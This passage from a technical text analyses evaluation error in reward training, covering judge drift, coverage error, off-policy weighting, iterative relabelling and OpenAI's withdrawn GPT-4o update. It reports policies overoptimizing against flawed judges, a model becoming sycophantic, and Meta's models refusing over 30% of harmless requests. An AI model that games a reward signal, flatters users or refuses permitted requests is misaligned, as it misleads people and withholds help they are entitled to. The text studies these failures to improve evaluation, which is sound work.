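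Fitting a second model to a separate sample removes the spurious gain on average if the first model's errors are pure chance, but the second model will repeat any errors that come from the form of the model. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose the benefit of a dose rises steadily to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted through the origin has a typical error of only about six points over all doses. But it leads us to choose the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. A line fitted to a new sample would lead to the same choice and make the same prediction.

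A flexible enough model could describe that curve, but analysts normally restrain such models with regularization, which keeps estimates small until the data support them. In the paper's other example, outcomes depend on a personal trait and not on location, and nearly everyone in the data lives in location B, so the data barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Regularization splits the effect evenly between these two explanations, and the model wrongly predicts that people with a low value of the trait would do better in location A. If the trait's true effect is b, the predicted gain from moving them to A averages about 0.2b, and models fitted to separate samples predict similar gains. The proof assumes that location A becomes rarer as the sample grows. If the proportions stayed fixed and the model had the right form, the bias would eventually vanish.

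The researchers also simulated refugee placement with 43 locations, 33,000 past cases and 1,000 new arrivals. They designed the outcomes so that no assignment could raise expected employment. Evaluating the assignments with the model that had chosen them still showed gains of around 60%. Using models refitted to resampled versions of the training data removed most of the bias for one type of model, reduced it for another and did not reduce it for a third. The simulation did not test evaluation models fitted to entirely separate samples, so the evidence for using separate samples is theoretical.

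In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) defended the real refugee study that the simulation imitates. Several of them had written that study. They checked its predictions using the observed outcomes of refugees whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have. On the original data, the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points in employment. The check gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. They found no sign of a winner's curse and suggest that regularization may instead have made their models too cautious. However, the interval includes both no gain and twice the predicted one. Bastani and colleagues claim only that this way of evaluating the real assignments can't show that they worked, not that they were ineffective.

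Two judges fitted to separate sets of preference pairs are in a similar position. If both learned from the same kinds of output, they may make the same mistake about unfamiliar ones, such as answers far longer than any in their training data. But reward training has an advantage over refugee placement, because a team can show people what the new policy wrote, while nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city.

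Separate samples also work well when people do the scoring, such as when they make fresh comparisons for a chosen checkpoint. Bastani and colleagues note that the average outcome of each option in a short, fixed list is an unbiased estimate, so splitting the data is enough to remove the winner's curse.

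## Repeated rounds in which the outputs and the judge change

Fresh comparisons remove the winner's curse, but they are a good guide only if they come from the current source of data. In an image benchmark, that source stays the same because a new classifier doesn't change what photographs look like. In reward training, the policy writes the outputs the judge scores, and each round of training changes them. Preference pairs from an earlier round therefore test the judge on outputs the policy may no longer produce.

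Public benchmarks for judges have a similar weakness because they contain outputs from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a judge's accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading when the current policy's outputs are very different from those in the benchmark.

### A judge that passes the old test

Suppose a judge that scores condolence letters agrees with people on 80% of pairs of plain letters, but on only 55% of pairs of long, ornate ones. The starting policy mostly wrote plain letters, and the team built a holdout of 500 pairs from them. The judge slightly overrates ornate letters, so after training the policy mostly writes those.

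| Source of the pairs | Plain pairs | Ornate pairs | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (the holdout) | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% = 75% |
| Current policy | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60% |

The coverage error is 15 points regardless of how often the team has used the holdout. A team using it for the first time today would expect a score of 75%, give or take two points of chance error, and would still be 15 points too optimistic about the current outputs.

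If the team had reused the holdout to pick the judge from 20 equally good candidates with independent errors, the judge's holdout score would be inflated by another 3.6 points on average. Testing the judge on fresh pairs from the starting policy would remove those 3.6 points but not the other 15. About a hundred comparisons of current outputs would usually be enough to detect the larger error.

Coverage error can also lead the team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a rival judge agrees with people on 72% of pairs, both in the old holdout and among the current outputs. It scores three points lower than the first judge on the old holdout but 12 points higher on the current outputs. The new ImageNet photographs, by contrast, hardly changed the ranking of the models.

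### Judges tested on later batches

Nie and colleagues published figures from Meta's social chat models that show a similar pattern. They trained four judges in late 2024, each on all the preference pairs collected up to a certain date, and tested every judge on every batch. The table gives each judge's accuracy on pairs of responses to stored conversations.

| Judge's latest training batch | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
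|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The first judge scored 15 points lower on a batch dated less than a month after its own. On later batches of pairs from live chats, the judges scored only 50–55%, hardly better than guessing.

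All four judges are within three points of one another on the September pairs but almost 19 points apart on the December pairs. A team that tested them only on the September pairs would therefore learn almost nothing about which judge to use in December.

Changes in the policy's outputs may not explain the whole drop. The batches may also differ in their users and topics. If a judge's own batch included pairs it had trained on, some of the drop would be ordinary overfitting. The team made few changes to its instructions for annotators, so new labelling rules are a less likely cause.

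Old data can also make training less effective. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a trial with real users, the policy trained on the newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly users engage at all.

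### Getting more out of old pairs

Collecting more pairs from the starting policy would not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a judge that cannot match human preferences on every possible output. They show that training it to be as accurate as possible on the starting policy's outputs generally does not produce the best judge for the current policy, even with unlimited data.

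They propose giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

weight of a pair = (probability of both outputs under the current policy) / (probability of both outputs under the starting policy)

The same idea can correct a holdout score. In the condolence-letter example, ornate pairs are four times as common as before and plain pairs are a quarter as common. Weighting the ornate pairs in the old holdout by 4 and the plain pairs by 0.25 lowers the judge's score to the correct 60%. But the score now depends mostly on the 100 ornate pairs, so its standard error doubles to about four percentage points. If the holdout had contained no ornate pairs, weighting could not have revealed the problem.

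Real weights are harder to use because small changes in each word's probability can multiply into an enormous change over a whole response. Ackermann and colleagues made the weights much more equal, in part by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01.

In each stage of their full method, they retrain the judge with new weights and then train the policy against it. The KL penalty is for moving away from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. With a larger reward model as the gold standard, three stages raised a summarization policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. Most of this improvement may have come from the new penalty. In a separate comparison with one run per method, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

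*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), an earlier proposal, deals with answers that labellers rarely compared. In its example, answer A is the best and B and C are equally poor. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, ordinary training keeps raising C's score relative to A's, because every increase fits that one label slightly better, and a policy optimized against the judge ends up choosing C.

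Their method gradually replaces the original labels with the judge's own predictions as training proceeds. The judge still learns from pairs with many comparisons, but a single comparison has little effect. This reduces overfitting to rare labels, but estimating how good C is would still require more comparisons.

### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf and colleagues studied what happens when a team collects new labels in every round. They simulated the process with AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions, and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 million or 160 million. Each round had four steps:

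1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new judge on the labelled pairs.
4. They train a policy against the judge for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they compare the judge's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 instructions reserved for testing.

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method, and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

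| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs to train the judge on | The newest, a sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all pairs worked best |
| How to use earlier judges | Ignore them, combine their scores, or average their weights | Little difference with the smaller judges |
| Where to start the policy | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a point in between | The original policy was the most reliable |

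In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at similar distances with all three ways of choosing pairs, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

The results for the newest pairs alone are the most informative about coverage error. The fourth judge had 1,000 pairs, the same number as the first, so extra data cannot explain why it held up better. It probably did so because its pairs came from a policy that had already been through reward training, so they were more like the outputs it would have to score. Using all 4,000 pairs did better still, as we would expect, since Gao and colleagues found that judges with more comparisons were harder to exploit.

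Combining judges helped more when the judges were larger. By the fourth round, using either the average or the lowest score from judges with 160 million parameters came close to the results from pooling all the pairs. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the newest judge.

When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new judge. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's outputs losing variety after so much training. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Returning to the original policy avoided the problem but discarded the previous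 round's progress.

Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. The average scores didn't show some of the disagreement between the judge and the gold model. Two models can give similar average scores even if one greatly overrates a few outputs. In every round, the full distributions of the two models' scores moved apart again as the policy diverged.

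More rounds might not lead to a stable judge, meaning one that stays the same when it is retrained on the outputs of the policy it was used to train. A theorem about such feedback loops guarantees steady convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally does not hold in reward training.

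The remaining overoptimization comes from judge error, since both models scored the same responses to unseen instructions. The gold model's labels also lacked the disagreement found among human labelers, so new human labels might work less well.

### Which labels are new in practice

If a team set aside some of its newly labelled pairs as a holdout in every round, each holdout would influence only one round of decisions. Developers rarely relabelled or replaced image benchmarks, so reward training could then have less reuse error than ImageNet.

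The main drawback is that each holdout is smaller. A team with 2,000 comparisons for four rounds could use 500 in each, which would raise the standard error of a judge's accuracy from about one point to two. That increase is worth accepting if the alternative is a coverage error of 15 points.

How much new labels help depends on how the team uses them. If they all go into training the judge, none are left for a holdout. The labeled outputs also come from the policy as it was at the start of the round, while the judge has to score outputs from the policy as it changes. New labels also do not remove a bias that the annotators share.

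Nie and colleagues describe which parts of their process changed between versions.

| Part of the process | How often it changed |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs for training judges | New batches, added to the old ones |
| Selected responses for supervised training | Rebuilt from recent user conversations for each model |
| Prompts for comparing models by judge score | Updated periodically and kept separate from training conversations |
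| Human comparisons before the public launch | New conversations with the models under comparison |
| Trials with real users | New trial for every model update |
| Public benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K | Fixed |

The team used the fixed benchmarks to check that the models had not lost general ability, not to get the highest possible scores. This recipe therefore involves much less reuse than ImageNet did, although the team could still have consulted the same prompts several times between updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists evaluation prompts among the things that production teams update. But practice varies, and Amazon collected no new human labels for its Rufus-Air recipe.

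New labels can also correct a specific fault. Meta's judge scored English replies higher even when the user had written in Hindi. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this and added examples of the problem to the policy's training data. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A larger holdout from the old source would have helped only if it contained enough Hindi conversations to reveal the fault.

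### What happens after a wrong acceptance

Nie and colleagues updated the prompts but still deployed a disappointing model. On prompts from user conversations, their judge preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for most of the successful versions. In the trial with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth barely changed.

The researchers blame overoptimization against the judge. Version 12 won only 43.7% of the judge's comparisons on prompts from internal testing, which was a warning sign. Because the team kept evaluation conversations separate from training conversations, judge error is a more likely explanation than reuse. Part of the gap may also exist because the judge learned mainly from annotators' preferences, while the trial measured users' behaviour. The team now treats a judge win rate above 65% as a warning. That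 limit is based largely on one failure, though the next three versions did better.

Inflated benchmark scores usually don't change how models rank, so researchers who build on the top model still start from a good one. In reward training, an accepted policy can also influence the next round's data, because it may generate the outputs that people compare.

Suppose a policy flatters the user in a share p of its replies, and annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. If flattery in one reply is independent of flattery in the other, exactly one reply flatters in a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. Annotators can choose between a flattering reply and a non-flattering one only in those pairs.

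| Replies that flatter | Pairs in which only one reply flatters | Number in a batch of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 18% | 180 |
| 99% | 2% | 20 |

A policy that nearly always flatters produces very little data that could teach the next judge to penalize flattery. Ordinary accuracy checks on the new pairs would not reveal this gap, because nearly all of those pairs are about something other than flattery. Teams can reduce the problem by including outputs from other models. Nie and colleagues drew alternative replies from several policies or generated them with rewriting instructions, and annotators sometimes rewrote poor replies.

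Patterns in an old model's outputs can also spread through the conversations used in training. Nie and colleagues found that their model tended to copy undesirable patterns from its prompts, which included earlier parts of the conversation. For example, it overused phrases such as "OMG". The team removed such phrases from the training data and prompts, and their frequency in real conversations fell by 60%.

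Mistakes do not always build up from round to round. In internal tests, Meta's models' refusal rate on harmless requests rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 but was around 20% by version 15. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team brought it down by changing its annotation guidelines and training data. The team was measuring both behaviours, and a fault that nobody measures could last much longer.

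### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, a fault the company was not measuring. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

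Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable offline tests and user trial, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the wrongly accepted update reached a very large number of people within days. However, OpenAI does not report that the model's outputs affected later training data.

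The account best supports judge error as the explanation, but this depends on which human score matters. The ratings and the trial may have measured quite well how much replies pleased users in the moment. But if the goal was the considered judgement of people who regard flattery as a fault, a reward based on thumbs-up ratings was too generous to flattering replies. This goal is closer to what OpenAI says it wanted, since its guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

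Coverage error may also have contributed. OpenAI says its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. This could mean that the test prompts rarely elicited sycophancy, that nobody scored the responses for it, or both. Only the first is coverage error, and OpenAI gives no figures that would show which happened.

OpenAI does not mention holdout reuse as a cause. It may well have used the same offline tests for many updates, since it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it reports no comparison between old and fresh test items. The user trial is some evidence against reuse as the main explanation. Its results were also favourable, and reuse of a fixed set of test prompts could not have inflated them, because the trial measured how people responded to the new model in actual use.

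OpenAI's planned remedies also addressed what it measured and how it made decisions. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.
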